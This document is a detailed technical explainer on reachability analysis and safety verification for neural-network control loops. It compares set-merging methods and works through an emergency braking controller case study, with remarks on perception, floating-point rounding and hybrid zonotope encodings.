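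Computing the hull can be slow if the polytopes are in inequality form. Let one polytope be all p with Hp ≤ g and the other all q with Jq ≤ h. A point of the hull is a weighted average x = λp + (1 − λ)q, with λ between 0 and 1. Writing P for λp and Q for (1 − λ)q makes every condition linear:

x = P + Q, HP ≤ λg, JQ ≤ (1 − λ)h, 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

To get inequalities in x alone, the program has to eliminate P, Q and λ. Elimination methods typically have doubly exponential complexity, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) point out in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*. The program can instead list the corners of all the polytopes, find the hull of those points and convert it back to inequalities. This is fast in the plane, where Xiang and colleagues used it, but converting between inequalities and corners makes it slow in higher dimensions.

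A star doesn't need the elimination, since it can keep the extra quantities as predicate variables. For stars ⟨cᵢ, Vᵢ, Pᵢ⟩ whose predicates Cᵢαᵢ ≤ dᵢ are bounded, the hull is the set of all

x = Σ(λᵢcᵢ + Vᵢβᵢ), where Cᵢβᵢ ≤ λᵢdᵢ, λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σλᵢ = 1

The program can write this star down without solving any LPs, but merging replaces rapid growth in the number of stars with rapid growth in the number of variables. N stars with m variables each give one star with about N(m + 1) variables, so a hundred stars with two variables each become a star with about 300. If the network cuts that star into a hundred pieces, the next hull has about 30,000 variables.

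If the unsafe set is a half-space, such as all states with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, replacing the exact union with its convex hull cannot cause a false alarm in the current cycle. The safe states then form a convex set, so if that set contains the whole union, it also contains the hull. The hull can still cause a false alarm in a later cycle, because the successors of its extra states may be unsafe.

### The 2018 example

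Using convex hulls, Xiang and colleagues proved their two-mode loop safe up to cycle 5 but could not determine whether it was safe up to cycle 10. By then the hulls overlapped the unsafe square, where x₁ and x₂ are both between 3 and 5, although no simulated trajectory entered it.

The printed matrices help explain this. As long as neurons 3 and 4 are both on, two cycles of the loop multiply the distance between states by about 1.5 in one direction. If both are off, the factor is about 1.3. The exact reachable set therefore stretches too, and any extra states the hull adds move apart at the same rate. The paper does not specify whether the program also paired every state with every control input. If it did, the sets would have been too large even without the hulls.

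The overlap at cycle 10 could therefore be a false alarm, or the simulations could have missed a narrow group of initial states that does lead to the square. With only two state variables and four hidden neurons, keeping the full list for ten cycles would probably be feasible and would settle the question.

### The interval hull

Tran and colleagues judged convex hulls of stars too expensive and used the interval hull instead. To find it, the program minimises and maximises each state variable over each star:

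cᵢ + Vᵢα, subject to Cα ≤ d

This takes two LPs per state variable per star, or 2nN for N stars with n state variables. The program then takes the smallest minimum and the largest maximum of each variable across all the stars. For the bent line, the flat segment gives −1 to 0 for x₁ and only 0 for x₂, while the sloping segment gives 0 to 1 for both. The combined ranges are −1 to 1 for x₁ and 0 to 1 for x₂.

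The quick range estimates from the star-set method can also reduce the number of LPs here. If a star's estimated range already lies inside the box found so far, the star can't enlarge the box and needs no LPs.

The box becomes the next cycle's star. The star's centre is the midpoint of the box, its basis matrix is diagonal with half of each side length as entries, and its predicate is −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 for each of the n variables. The inequalities from earlier cuts and the variables for earlier disturbances disappear. Unlike those in the exact method, the LPs therefore don't get larger from one cycle to the next.

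In the braking study, the time per cycle stayed at about two seconds with boxes. Five cycles took 10.1 seconds with boxes and 12.5 seconds with the exact method. Fifty cycles took 104 seconds with boxes and 831 seconds with the exact method, and the error in the box's bounds stayed close to zero for the first 45. With boxes, the misprint in the published loop algorithm has no effect if the initial set is a single star, because each cycle then starts with one star and there are no earlier results to delete.

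A box is also exact for a common kind of safety check, in which the unsafe set bounds only one variable, such as a distance of zero or less. The box intersects such a set only if one of the stars does.

### A limited union of boxes

A program can also keep several boxes and merge them only when there are too many. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) do this in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, which analyses the ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of two aircraft. The controller chooses one of five turn rates every second, so the program stores each box of states paired with one command.

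Each cycle, the program uses guaranteed bounds on the aircraft's motion to find the box that a pair leads to one second later. It also bounds the network's outputs over the current box and lists every command that could be chosen. Each such command forms a new pair with the new box. One pair can therefore lead to five, so 20 cycles could produce 5²⁰ pairs, or about 95 trillion.

To prevent this, Clavière and colleagues set a limit Γ on the number of pairs. When the list is longer than that, the program does the following:

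1. It groups the pairs by command.
2. Within each group, it measures the distance between the centres of every two boxes.
3. It takes the two closest boxes from any group and replaces them with the smallest box that contains both.
4. It repeats these steps until at most Γ pairs remain.

The program never joins boxes with different commands, because every state in the joined box could then occur with either command. Γ must therefore be at least the number of commands. Clavière and colleagues used the minimum of five, which leaves one box per command if all five are possible. Because the number of pairs per cycle is then bounded, the total time grows only linearly with the number of cycles. Even with so few boxes, the analysis proved 90.3% of the possible initial states safe.

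When a ReLU controller sets its control input directly from the current state, the program doesn't need these labels. It recomputes the inputs from the state set in every cycle, so it can join any two boxes.

The distance between centres is easy to compute, but it can be a poor guide because it ignores the shape of the boxes. A long flat box and a tall thin one can have the same centre, in which case the rule joins them first. If each is 2 long and 0.2 wide and they form a cross, they cover an area of 0.76, but the joined box covers 4.

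The distance between boxes also depends on the units. Clavière and colleagues measure position in feet and the intruder's heading in radians, so two boxes 10 ft apart with opposite headings count as closer than two boxes 20 ft apart with the same heading, even though joining the first two produces a box that includes half of all headings. Scaling the variables would help. The program could also join the pair that would widen the boxes least.

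### Boxes from a grid

Xiang and Johnson (2018) also use unions of boxes in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, but to estimate the control set. They divide the network's input set into a grid and compute an output box for each cell. Because each cell is a box, they can calculate every neuron's range from the weights without cuts or LPs. This works for any activation function that never decreases, including tanh.

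(The printed formula for these bounds adds the neuron's bias once for every input, when it should add it only once. A program that followed it could get a range that doesn't contain the neuron's real values.)

In a test with two inputs and seven tanh neurons, a 10 × 10 grid gave 100 boxes in 0.06 seconds and a 50 × 50 grid gave 2,500 in 0.38 seconds. The finer grid fitted the output set more closely. But with more inputs, the number of cells soon becomes too large. Twenty divisions per variable give 400 cells for two inputs and 64 million for six.

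In each cycle of their control loop, Xiang and Johnson merge the results into one convex hull. They also add the control set to the whole state set, which pairs each state with control inputs from every cell, and a finer grid can't correct this.

Adding each output box only to the cell that produced it would give a tighter result. Suppose the loop x⁺ = x − 0.5·max(0, x) has no disturbance, and its initial states, from −1 to 1, are divided into cells of width 0.25. The last cell runs from 0.75 to 1 and produces control inputs from −0.5 to −0.375, so its next states lie between 0.25 and 0.625. Over all the cells, the result is the interval [−1, 0.625], which is much closer to the exact [−1, 0.5] than the [−1.5, 1] obtained without matching boxes to cells. With this change, halving the cell width halves the error.

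### Templates with chosen directions

A box has sides in fixed directions, so the program only has to find the position of each side. The same method works for other polytopes. A template is a list of directions a₁ to aₜ, and for each direction the program finds the largest value bᵢ of aᵢx over all states in the N stars being merged. The merged set consists of all x with aᵢx ≤ bᵢ for every i. Computing it takes tN LPs. The interval hull is the special case with two directions per variable.

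Adding the directions x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ to the box around the bent line reduces its area from 2 to 1 and excludes the unsafe state (−0.5, 0.8). Only three directions are necessary to get the convex hull exactly:

−x₂ ≤ 0

x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0

2x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1

This takes six LPs for the two stars, while the box takes eight. Good directions can therefore give a better result with fewer LPs, but they are hard to choose in advance because the set changes shape from cycle to cycle.

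Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, use fixed templates and don't cut the sets. They bound the network from above and below by affine functions of the state, which keeps some of the link between states and control inputs, and compute one bound per direction per cycle. The bounds are loose for large sets, so they divide the initial set into smaller parts. Compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, this reduced the excess by a factor of 5 in 1/150 of the time.

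Entesari and Fazlyab's templates instead change with the loop. Suppose the current set is described by Cx ≤ d, and the next layer or plant step computes y = Wx + b. If W is invertible, then

CW⁻¹y ≤ d + CW⁻¹b

so the rows of CW⁻¹ are exactly the directions that the new set needs. If W isn't invertible, the program uses the pseudoinverse W⁺, a substitute that exists for every matrix. There are then two cases, assuming that W has full rank:

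- If the layer has more outputs than inputs, the image is flat in some directions. The program adds those directions to the template, which again fits exactly.
- If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the image is a projection. The directions CW⁺ are then only a reasonable guess.

After a ReLU layer, the program adds one direction per neuron, because the outputs can't be negative. It removes any direction within about 11 degrees of another, since the list would otherwise become very long.

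To find the bounds, the program treats all the cycles so far as one deep network and maximises each aᵢx(k) over the initial box, rather than starting from the previous template. It uses branch and bound, repeatedly dividing the initial box, estimating the largest possible value over each part, and discarding the parts that can't contain the maximum. Every bound is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. Only the directions carry over between cycles, so an error in one cycle's set can't enlarge the next.

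The disadvantage is that the network gets deeper every cycle, and in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of initial state variables. On a loop with two state variables, the method computed 74 bounds over six cycles in 10 seconds, while Everett and colleagues' method, with four bounds per cycle, took 1 to 6 seconds. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, the method took 214 seconds for 12 cycles and Everett and colleagues' method took 19, but a version of theirs that divides the initial set evenly hadn't finished after 27 hours.

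Entesari and Fazlyab's sets were visibly tighter in both cases, but the paper shows this only in plots. Their method used about three times as many directions per cycle as Everett and colleagues', so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better directions from that of more accurate bounds. The quadrotor's initial box was very small, at most 0.1 wide in any variable, which makes branch and bound easier.

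### What a merged set no longer contains

Besides adding area, merging sets into a box loses all information about how the state variables depend on each other. On the bent line, x₁ − x₂ is always between −1 and 0. The convex hull gives the same range, but the box allows anything from −2 to 1. If the next cycle depends on this difference, as it would if x₁ and x₂ were the positions of two cars, the analysis includes situations that the controller never faces.

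Merging also removes the link between reachable states and initial states, because the new predicate variables describe only a position within the merged shape. If the merged set overlaps the unsafe set, we can't determine which initial states lead to the overlap, or whether any do.

Dividing the initial set restores part of this link. If the program analyses each part separately, it can report which parts it has proved safe and which remain undecided. Clavière and colleagues divided their initial set into 198,764 boxes. When the program couldn't prove a box safe, it halved the box along three variables, analysed the eight smaller boxes, and repeated this at most once.

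Merging also removes the predicate variable for an unknown constant, such as a driver's chosen speed. If the program then adds a new predicate variable for the constant, its value in the analysis can change after every merge. Treating the constant as an additional state variable avoids this, although merging into a box still loses the constant's relation to the other state variables.

### How the error builds up

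Let e(k) be the greatest distance from any point in the merged set at cycle k to the nearest reachable state. Suppose one cycle can increase the distance between two states by at most a factor L, and merging adds at most δ. Then

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + δ

If L is less than 1, the loop brings states closer together and the error never exceeds δ/(1 − L). For example, suppose δ = 0.1. If L = 0.8, the error stays below 0.5. If L = 1, the bound on the error grows by 0.1 per cycle. If L = 1.2, the bound reaches 2.6 after 10 cycles and 18.7 after 20.

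In the toy loop that produces the bent line, x₁ never changes and the controller overwrites x₂ in every cycle. The next two stars therefore form the same bent line whatever shape the program uses for the merged set, and the error from merging disappears each time. A program should therefore check the new stars against the unsafe set before merging them. In this loop that check is exact in every cycle, while checking the merged box would give a false alarm each time.

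A contracting loop doesn't always keep the error small, because δ can depend on the size of the set. Suppose a loop rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin in every cycle. A square keeps its size, but the smallest box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the program replaces the set with a box every cycle, the width grows by a factor of 32 in ten cycles, an example of what researchers call the wrapping effect.

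If the loop also multiplies the state by 0.8 each cycle, the exact set shrinks to 11% of its original size after ten cycles. The box, however, grows to 3.4 times its original width, because each cycle multiplies its width by 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13. The box shrinks only if the contraction factor is below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The same test works for any loop that stays within one activation pattern. If x⁺ = Mx + r, a box with half-widths w is followed by a box with half-widths |M|w, where |M| is M with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The exact set shrinks to a point if all the eigenvalues of M have absolute values below 1, but the boxes do so only if the same holds for |M|.

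Convex hulls don't cause wrapping here, because an affine function maps convex sets to convex sets. They add error only where the network makes the set nonconvex. An adaptive template also avoids wrapping, since its directions rotate with the loop. A fixed template with eight directions, 45 degrees apart, would fit this rotation exactly, but not a 30-degree rotation.

### When to merge

Merging after every cycle makes the running time predictable, because each cycle starts with one simple set. Each merge also adds error, so this approach suits loops that contract strongly or runs short enough for the error to remain harmless.

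With a threshold, the program keeps the exact stars until the list reaches a certain length, then merges them. If the list doubles every cycle and the limit is 1,000 stars, the program merges about once every ten cycles. This gives the loop more time to reduce the error from one merge before the next merge adds more. In the rotating loop with a contraction factor of 0.8, a box grows by 13% per cycle if the program merges every cycle. If it merges every fifth cycle, the box shrinks by more than half from one merge to the next, since 0.8⁵ × √2 is about 0.46. The longer list takes more memory and time, and the LPs get larger until the next merge.

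Grouping nearby sets works well when the reachable set has separate parts, for example because a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A single box or hull would also cover the obstacle, but one box per side can leave it out. If all the sets overlap, as in the loop that produces 2ᵏ copies of the same interval, one box works as well as several.

Templates adapted to the loop are more useful when the set stays in one piece but rotates or stretches diagonally, though they take more computation per cycle than a box. If a program uses them to merge the current stars without going back to the initial set, the merged set still fills in the bends that the network creates.

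In the table, N is the number of stars to merge, n is the number of state variables, m is the number of predicate variables per star, and t is the number of template directions.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full list | No merging, but the list can grow exponentially | Time and memory | Short runs, or finding the unsafe initial states |
| Convex hull | Low in the plane; otherwise slow conversions, or a star with about N(m + 1) variables | Fills in bends | Few state variables, or an unsafe half-space |
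| Interval hull | 2nN LPs | Loses all relations between variables | Long runs of strongly contracting loops |
| Up to Γ boxes | 2nN LPs, plus comparing the boxes | Depends on the joining rule | Reachable sets with separate parts, or discrete commands |
| Fixed template | tN LPs | Fits badly if the directions are wrong | Known relations, such as the distance between two cars |
| Adaptive template with bounds from the initial set | One branch-and-bound search per direction per cycle | Slow for large initial sets with many variables | Small initial sets and loops that rotate or stretch them |

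## Checking safety, with an emergency braking controller as the example

To check safety, a program intersects each reachable set with the unsafe set and solves an LP to determine whether the intersection is empty. If the sets are exact, the answer is either safe or unsafe. If the program has merged sets, it can prove safety but not a violation.

### The check

The program checks safety the same way it checks a network's outputs. For each star ⟨c, V, P⟩ at each cycle, it writes the unsafe set's inequalities in terms of α and adds them to P, giving the extended predicate P̄. An LP solver then looks for an α that satisfies P̄, which is a feasibility problem (an LP with no objective). If no such α exists, the star contains no unsafe state. If the unsafe set is a union of polytopes, the program solves one LP per polytope for each star.

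The one-dimensional loop x⁺ = x − 0.5·max(0, x), with initial states from −1 to 1, shows what the solutions mean. Suppose the states from 0.2 to 0.25 are unsafe. Negative states never change, so only the positive ones matter:

| Cycle | State for positive α | Initial states that are unsafe at this cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | α | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5α | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25α | 0.8 to 1 |

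From cycle 3 on, no state is above 0.125, so the three intervals contain every initial state that leads to a violation. In general, if the initial set is the star ⟨c₀, V₀, P₀⟩, each star that reaches the unsafe set contributes the initial states ⟨c₀, V₀, P̄⟩. This is the counterexample construction that Tran and colleagues proved for networks, applied to the whole loop. If the loop has disturbances, α also contains their values in each cycle, so each α that satisfies P̄ describes a complete run that ends in a violation.

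The three intervals cover 17.5% of the initial range. If all initial states are equally likely, this is also the probability of a violation. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that adds such quantitative results to the usual verdict.

### Safe, unsafe or undecided

If exact sets show that the loop is unsafe, the result is worth checking by simulating the loop from the initial state that the solver found. If the simulation doesn't end in the unsafe set, the solver's rounding may have produced a false solution.

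If the program has merged sets, a solution may be a state that merging added and the system cannot reach, so safety remains undecided unless the program finds a real counterexample. Tran and colleagues' NNV toolbox searches for one by simulating the control loop from 1,000 random initial states.

A search that finds no violation is weaker evidence of safety when violations are rare. In the one-dimensional loop, 1,000 random runs would almost certainly find a violation. If only one initial state in 1,000 led to a violation, there would be a 37% chance that all 1,000 runs missed it. If only one in 100,000 did, the chance would be 99%.

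### The braking system

Tran and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of check on a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle. The car travels at a constant speed until its perception system detects the vehicle, about 100 m ahead. A neural network then controls the brakes.

The researchers trained the network in CARLA, a driving simulator, using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and receives a score for the results. Each run began at 90 to 100 km/h (25 to 27.8 m/s). A collision reduced the score in proportion to the force of the impact. Stopping more than 5 m from the vehicle reduced it by 20 points, plus 1.6 for every metre beyond 5. Without this penalty, the network could have got a perfect score by stopping as early as possible.

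The training method, deep deterministic policy gradient, uses two networks. The critic estimates how good an action is in a given state, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates. Only the actor controls the car after training, so the safety analysis can ignore the critic. In a test run after 1,000 training episodes, the car was moving at 25.55 m/s when it began braking 97.3 m from the other vehicle. It stopped 1.9 m from that vehicle after 128 cycles (8.5 s).

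The control loop that Tran and colleagues analysed has three parts:

- The controller reads the distance d and the speed v. It has hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons and one output, the braking force, which it limits to values between 0 and 1.
- A second network, with 80 neurons, reads the braking force and the speed and outputs the car's acceleration. The researchers trained it because the plant's control input is an acceleration, not a braking force.
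- The linear plant updates the distance and the speed every 1/15 of a second.

The analysis can still be exact with a limit on the braking force, because the limited output is still piecewise linear. The program has to cut the set at 1 as well as at 0. To check the model, Tran and colleagues ran both it and CARLA from the same initial state and found that the trajectories matched closely.

### The time-to-collision requirement

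In the study, the car counted as safe only if it avoided a collision during the analysed period and, at every cycle, still had enough time to stop by braking fully.

The time to collision (TTC) is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle if its acceleration a stayed the same. It must be longer than τ(v), the time full braking takes to stop the car from speed v. Tran and colleagues used the car's full-braking behaviour to estimate τ(v) as v/12.5, which corresponds to a deceleration of 12.5 m/s².

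If the car is already braking hard enough to stop before the obstacle, it never gets there and the TTC is infinite. The researchers therefore used the inverse, 1/TTC, which is zero in that case. Otherwise, the TTC is the first time t at which vt + at²/2 = d, which gives

1/TTC = −a/(v − √(v² + 2ad)) if a ≠ 0

1/TTC = v/d if a = 0

Both cases are equal to

1/TTC = (v + √(v² + 2ad))/(2d)

This form is easier to use in a program because it doesn't divide by a number close to zero when a is small. If v² + 2ad is negative, the car stops in time and 1/TTC is zero.

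The requirement is then 1/TTC < 12.5/v. For example, a car 97 m from the obstacle, travelling at 25.5 m/s and braking at 3 m/s², has a 1/TTC of 0.174, well below the limit of 0.490. It would take 5.7 s to reach the obstacle, while full braking would stop it in 2.04 s.

At a constant speed, the requirement becomes d > v²/12.5. Full braking needs only half that distance, v²/25, which leaves a safety margin. The margin is smaller if the car is already braking, but any car that meets the requirement can still stop in time by braking fully.

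### Why exact sets can still leave the verdict undecided

This requirement is nonlinear in the state, so a linear program can't check it. Tran and colleagues' algorithm instead uses nonlinear optimisation to find the smallest and largest values of the nonlinear quantity over each reachable set, then checks whether the interval between them overlaps the unsafe values. If no interval does, the algorithm returns "safe". Otherwise it returns "uncertain", even if the reachable sets are exact.

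Suppose the exact reachable set is the line segment from a distance of 5 m and a speed of 5 m/s to a distance of 60 m and a speed of 20 m/s, and the car is neither braking nor accelerating. 1/TTC falls from 1 at the near end to 0.33 at the far end, while the limit 12.5/v falls from 2.5 to 0.625. Every state on the segment meets the requirement comfortably. The result nevertheless depends on how the program does the comparison:

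| What the program compares | Highest value | Limit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/TTC from the separate ranges of d and v, with the lowest limit | 4 | 0.625 | uncertain |
| 1/TTC over the segment, with the lowest limit | 1 | 0.625 | uncertain |
| 1/TTC − 12.5/v over the segment, with zero | −0.29 | 0 | safe |

The first comparison combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, although no state has both. The second uses only real states, but compares the 1/TTC of the nearest car with the limit for the fastest car. Only the last compares each state's 1/TTC with that state's own limit.

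In the braking experiment, Tran and colleagues estimated 1/TTC from the separate ranges of distance, speed and acceleration, and compared its highest value with the limit for the highest speed. This is the coarsest of the three comparisons. It can fail to prove that a safe car is safe, but it can't lead to an unsafe car being judged safe. It also doesn't require an optimiser, because 1/TTC increases with speed and acceleration and decreases with distance as long as the car is moving forward, so its highest value is always at the shortest distance, the highest speed and the weakest braking.

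Optimising over the set itself is more precise but riskier. The proof is valid only if the solver finds the global maximum, and many nonlinear solvers can stop at a local one. 1/TTC also has a jump that can lead to a wrong result. For a car 97 m away at 25.5 m/s, it drops from 0.13 to zero as soon as the deceleration exceeds 3.35 m/s².

If the only aim is to ensure that full braking can still stop the car, the simpler condition d > v²/25 is enough. The states that satisfy it form a convex region, so a polytope satisfies the condition exactly when all its corners do. With exact reachable sets, checking the corners would therefore determine exactly whether the condition holds.

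### Results for one set of initial states

Tran and colleagues first analysed initial distances from 97 to 97.5 m and speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. They ran the exact star method and the version that merges the stars into a box after every cycle, both on a four-core computer:

| Cycles | Exact stars (s) | Boxes (s) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12.47 | 10.07 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 32.24 | 21.09 | 1.5 |
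| 20 | 162.95 | 42.86 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 400.13 | 63.98 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 532.1 | 83.3 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 831 | 104.44 | 8.0 |

The exact method took about 2.5 seconds per cycle over the first five cycles and 30 seconds per cycle over the last ten. The time per cycle grew far more slowly than it would have by doubling every cycle.

The error of the boxes is the largest difference between their bounds and those of the exact sets. It was almost zero for the first 45 cycles and still very small in the last five. This measure doesn't count combinations of distance and speed that are in the box but not in the exact set. That doesn't matter here, because the safety check uses only the ranges of distance and speed.

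The older polyhedron and interval methods, whose sets became too large after only two cycles, couldn't prove the car safe.

The researchers wanted the proof to cover at least the time full braking would take, which at 25 m/s is two seconds, or 30 cycles. They checked 60 cycles, and the highest possible 1/TTC stayed below the limit throughout. The modelled car is therefore safe for four seconds from these initial states.

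A car that starts 97 m away at 25.5 m/s and never brakes would still meet the requirement at cycle 26, but violate it at cycle 27 and hit the obstacle by cycle 58. A 30-cycle proof would therefore show little more than that the controller brakes at all, which is why the longer period matters.

### The highest speeds proved safe

Tran and colleagues then looked for the highest safe speed at each distance. They divided the distances from 10 to 100 m into nine ranges. For each range, they started with speeds the program could prove safe and raised the upper limit in small steps until the verdict became uncertain. Each check covered 50 cycles, or 3.3 seconds.

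The table compares their results with two simple cases, calculated from the study's formulas for the shortest distance in each range. The third column gives the highest speed at which a car that never brakes would meet the requirement for 50 cycles. The last column gives the highest speed from which full braking could stop the car in time.

| Initial distance (m) | Highest speed proved safe (m/s) | Never braking (m/s) | Full braking (m/s) |
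| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–20 | 4 | 2.8 | 15.8 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 5.3 | 22.4 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 7.6 | 27.4 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 9.7 | 31.6 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 11.7 | over 35 |
| 60–70 | 19 | 13.6 | over 35 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 15.3 | over 35 |
| 80–90 | 24 | 17.0 | over 35 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 18.7 | over 35 |

(The study considered speeds up to 35 m/s.)

Between 30 and 50 m, the speeds proved safe are barely higher than those that would be safe for a car that never brakes. Such a car would first violate the requirement at cycle 47 if it started 30 m away at 8 m/s, and at cycle 48 if it started 40 m away at 10 m/s. Very light braking would meet the requirement for all 50 cycles, so the proof is little evidence of how well the controller brakes. From 50 m upwards, the difference is larger and the proof depends much more on the controller's braking.

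The proved speeds are also far below what full braking would allow. This may be because the controller learned to stop close to the obstacle, which doesn't require hard braking from about 100 m away. During training, it never had to start braking from 20 m away. But the low speeds could also come from the analysis, since each initial set is 10 m wide and the check uses separate ranges.

The table shows the speeds that the method could prove safe for 50 cycles, rather than the entire safe region that the paper's abstract describes. The real limit could be much higher, because an uncertain verdict doesn't necessarily mean that the car is unsafe. The study's claim that the search finds the maximum safe speed to within one step therefore doesn't hold. At 90 to 100 m, the proven limit of 26 m/s is about 94 km/h, so the proof covers only the lower part of the speed range used in training.

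### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the car only as the model's equations and networks describe it. The distance equation uses the speed at the start of each cycle, which introduces a small error. During a complete stop from 25.5 m/s, the model overestimates the distance travelled by about 0.85 m if the acceleration is constant within each cycle, so the error is on the safe side.

The 80-neuron network is a bigger source of uncertainty because it learned how a simulated car responds to the brakes, and a real car on a wet road will respond differently. The braking limit of 12.5 m/s² is also more than most road cars can manage, at about 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity. At 8 m/s², stopping from 25 m/s takes 3.1 s and 39 m instead of 2 s and 25 m.

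Small modelling errors can change the result of a safety check. In a cruise control test, Tran and colleagues found that every case they had proved safe became unsafe when they added a small friction term. If the error has a known bound, the program can include it as a disturbance, and the proof then covers every car whose error stays within that bound.

**Perception.** The controller in the model receives the exact distance and speed. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analysed a later braking system whose controller reads camera images. There is no known way to describe mathematically every image a camera could produce at a given distance, so they trained another network to generate images from the distance and four variables that represent other differences between images. They then analysed this network together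 with the controller.

The researchers divided the states, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. They simulated a convolutional controller running 20 times a second and found safety violations in 3,463 cells. By analysing three cycles at a time, they proved another 2,669 cells safe, which left 3,868 undecided.

Analysing one cycle at a time proved no cells safe, because the program rounds each reachable set outwards to whole cells. Each cell is 0.6 m wide, so in the analysis even a car moving at 0.3 m/s or less can advance a whole cell every twentieth of a second and cross the full 60 m in about five seconds. When Cai and colleagues ran the controller only five times a second, braking became slightly worse, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%.

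Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduced the 3,868 undecided cells to 2,752. They showed, without analysing the network, that some cells were safe because drag alone would stop the car in time even if the controller never braked. The remaining cells may also be safe.

All these results hold only for the generated images. Cai and colleagues point out that the results don't guarantee safety in the real world, where a camera can produce images that the generator can't.

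**Time between samples.** The reachable sets leave out the states between samples, but checking the distance at each sample is enough to rule out a collision with a stopped vehicle. As long as the car moves forwards, the distance only decreases, so if it is positive at the end of a cycle, it was positive throughout. The TTC requirement could still fail briefly between samples. In other systems, the check can miss a collision between samples, for example if a vehicle crosses the car's path.

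The longest proof covers 60 cycles, but the car took 128 to stop in the test run, so the proof doesn't show that the controller completes the stop safely. It does show that the modelled car could still avoid a collision if a backup system took over at cycle 60 and braked fully.

A complete proof would continue until the speed had reached zero in every reachable state, with the distance still positive. At about two seconds per cycle, 128 cycles with boxes would take less than five minutes, but the boxes might not stay small enough, since their error had begun to grow after cycle 45. The analysis would also have to stop each trajectory when its speed reaches zero, because the linear plant model allows a braking car to go into reverse.

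The reachable sets describe a network that computes with real numbers, but the network in a car uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

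Szász and colleagues used such differences to build classification networks with a hidden switch. The networks behaved normally in exact arithmetic but changed their answers on a particular computer setup. None of the verifiers they tested detected the switch. A normal controller has no such switch, and rounding will usually change its output only slightly, but even a slight change can matter if the car only just meets the requirement. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because its rounding error has a known bound that a verifier can take into account.

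## Exact methods that avoid a long list of sets

The exact star method stores a separate set for every path through the network, so the number of sets can double with each neuron that splits a set. A hybrid zonotope describes the union of these sets with one system of equations that has an on/off variable for each neuron. Other exact methods avoid long lists by finding the pieces one at a time, or by using a type of network that has fewer pieces.

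### One description for many polytopes

A hybrid zonotope is the set of all points

x = c + G₁ξ + G₂s, where C₁ξ + C₂s = h

The vector c is the centre. The columns of G₁ are the continuous generators, and each entry of ξ can take any value from −1 to 1. The columns of G₂ are the binary generators, and each entry of s must be either −1 or 1. The linear equalities restrict which values of ξ and s can occur together.

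Fixing s leaves a constrained zonotope, which has only continuous generators and equality constraints. Every polytope can be written as a constrained zonotope, and a constrained zonotope is a special kind of star with predicate variables ξ. A hybrid zonotope with q binary variables is therefore a union of up to 2^q polytopes, many of which may be empty.

For example, Zhang and Xu used an initial set with centre (2.5, 0), continuous generators (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), one binary generator (0.25, 0) and no equality constraints. The set consists of two separate squares centred at (2.25, 0) and (2.75, 0).

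### Encoding one ReLU neuron

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −α and β, and let y be its output. The possible pairs (z, y) form a flat segment from (−α, 0) to (0, 0) and a sloping segment from (0, 0) to (β, β). *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* combines the two segments into one hybrid zonotope:

y = β(1 − ξ₂)/2

z = y − α(ξ₁ + s)/2

ξ₁ + ξ₃ = 1 − s

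ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 1 + s

If s = 1, the last equation becomes ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2. Neither variable can exceed 1, so both are 1 and the output y is zero. The third equation leaves ξ₁ free, so z = −α(ξ₁ + 1)/2 ranges from −α to 0, which gives the flat segment. If s = −1, the third equation forces ξ₁ to be 1, so z = y. In this case ξ₂ is free, and varying it moves the point along the sloping segment.

With α = β = 1, for instance, an input of 0.4 corresponds to s = −1, ξ₁ = 1 and ξ₂ = 0.2. An input of −0.4 corresponds to s = 1, ξ₁ = −0.2 and ξ₂ = 1. The variables ξ₃ and ξ₄ are needed only because a hybrid zonotope allows equalities but not inequalities.

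If s could take any value between −1 and 1, the same equations would describe the triangle that the approximate star method uses.

### From one neuron to many cycles

The encoding uses four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equalities. Ortiz and colleagues got the same numbers by intersecting parallelograms. In a network, each neuron needs a third equality, which sets its input to the weighted sum from the previous layer. A network of n neurons therefore needs 4n continuous generators, n binary generators and 3n equalities, plus those of the input set.

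This describes every pair (x, u) of a state and the control input the network outputs for it. In each control cycle, the program restricts x to the current reachable set, which adds one equality per state variable, then applies the matrix [A B] to the pairs as before.

Every cycle adds another copy of the network's variables and equalities, so the description grows linearly with the number of cycles. For a controller with 80 neurons and a plant with two state variables, 50 cycles add 16,000 continuous generators, 4,000 binary generators and 12,100 equalities. The resulting description could represent up to 2^4000 polytopes, or about 10^1204.

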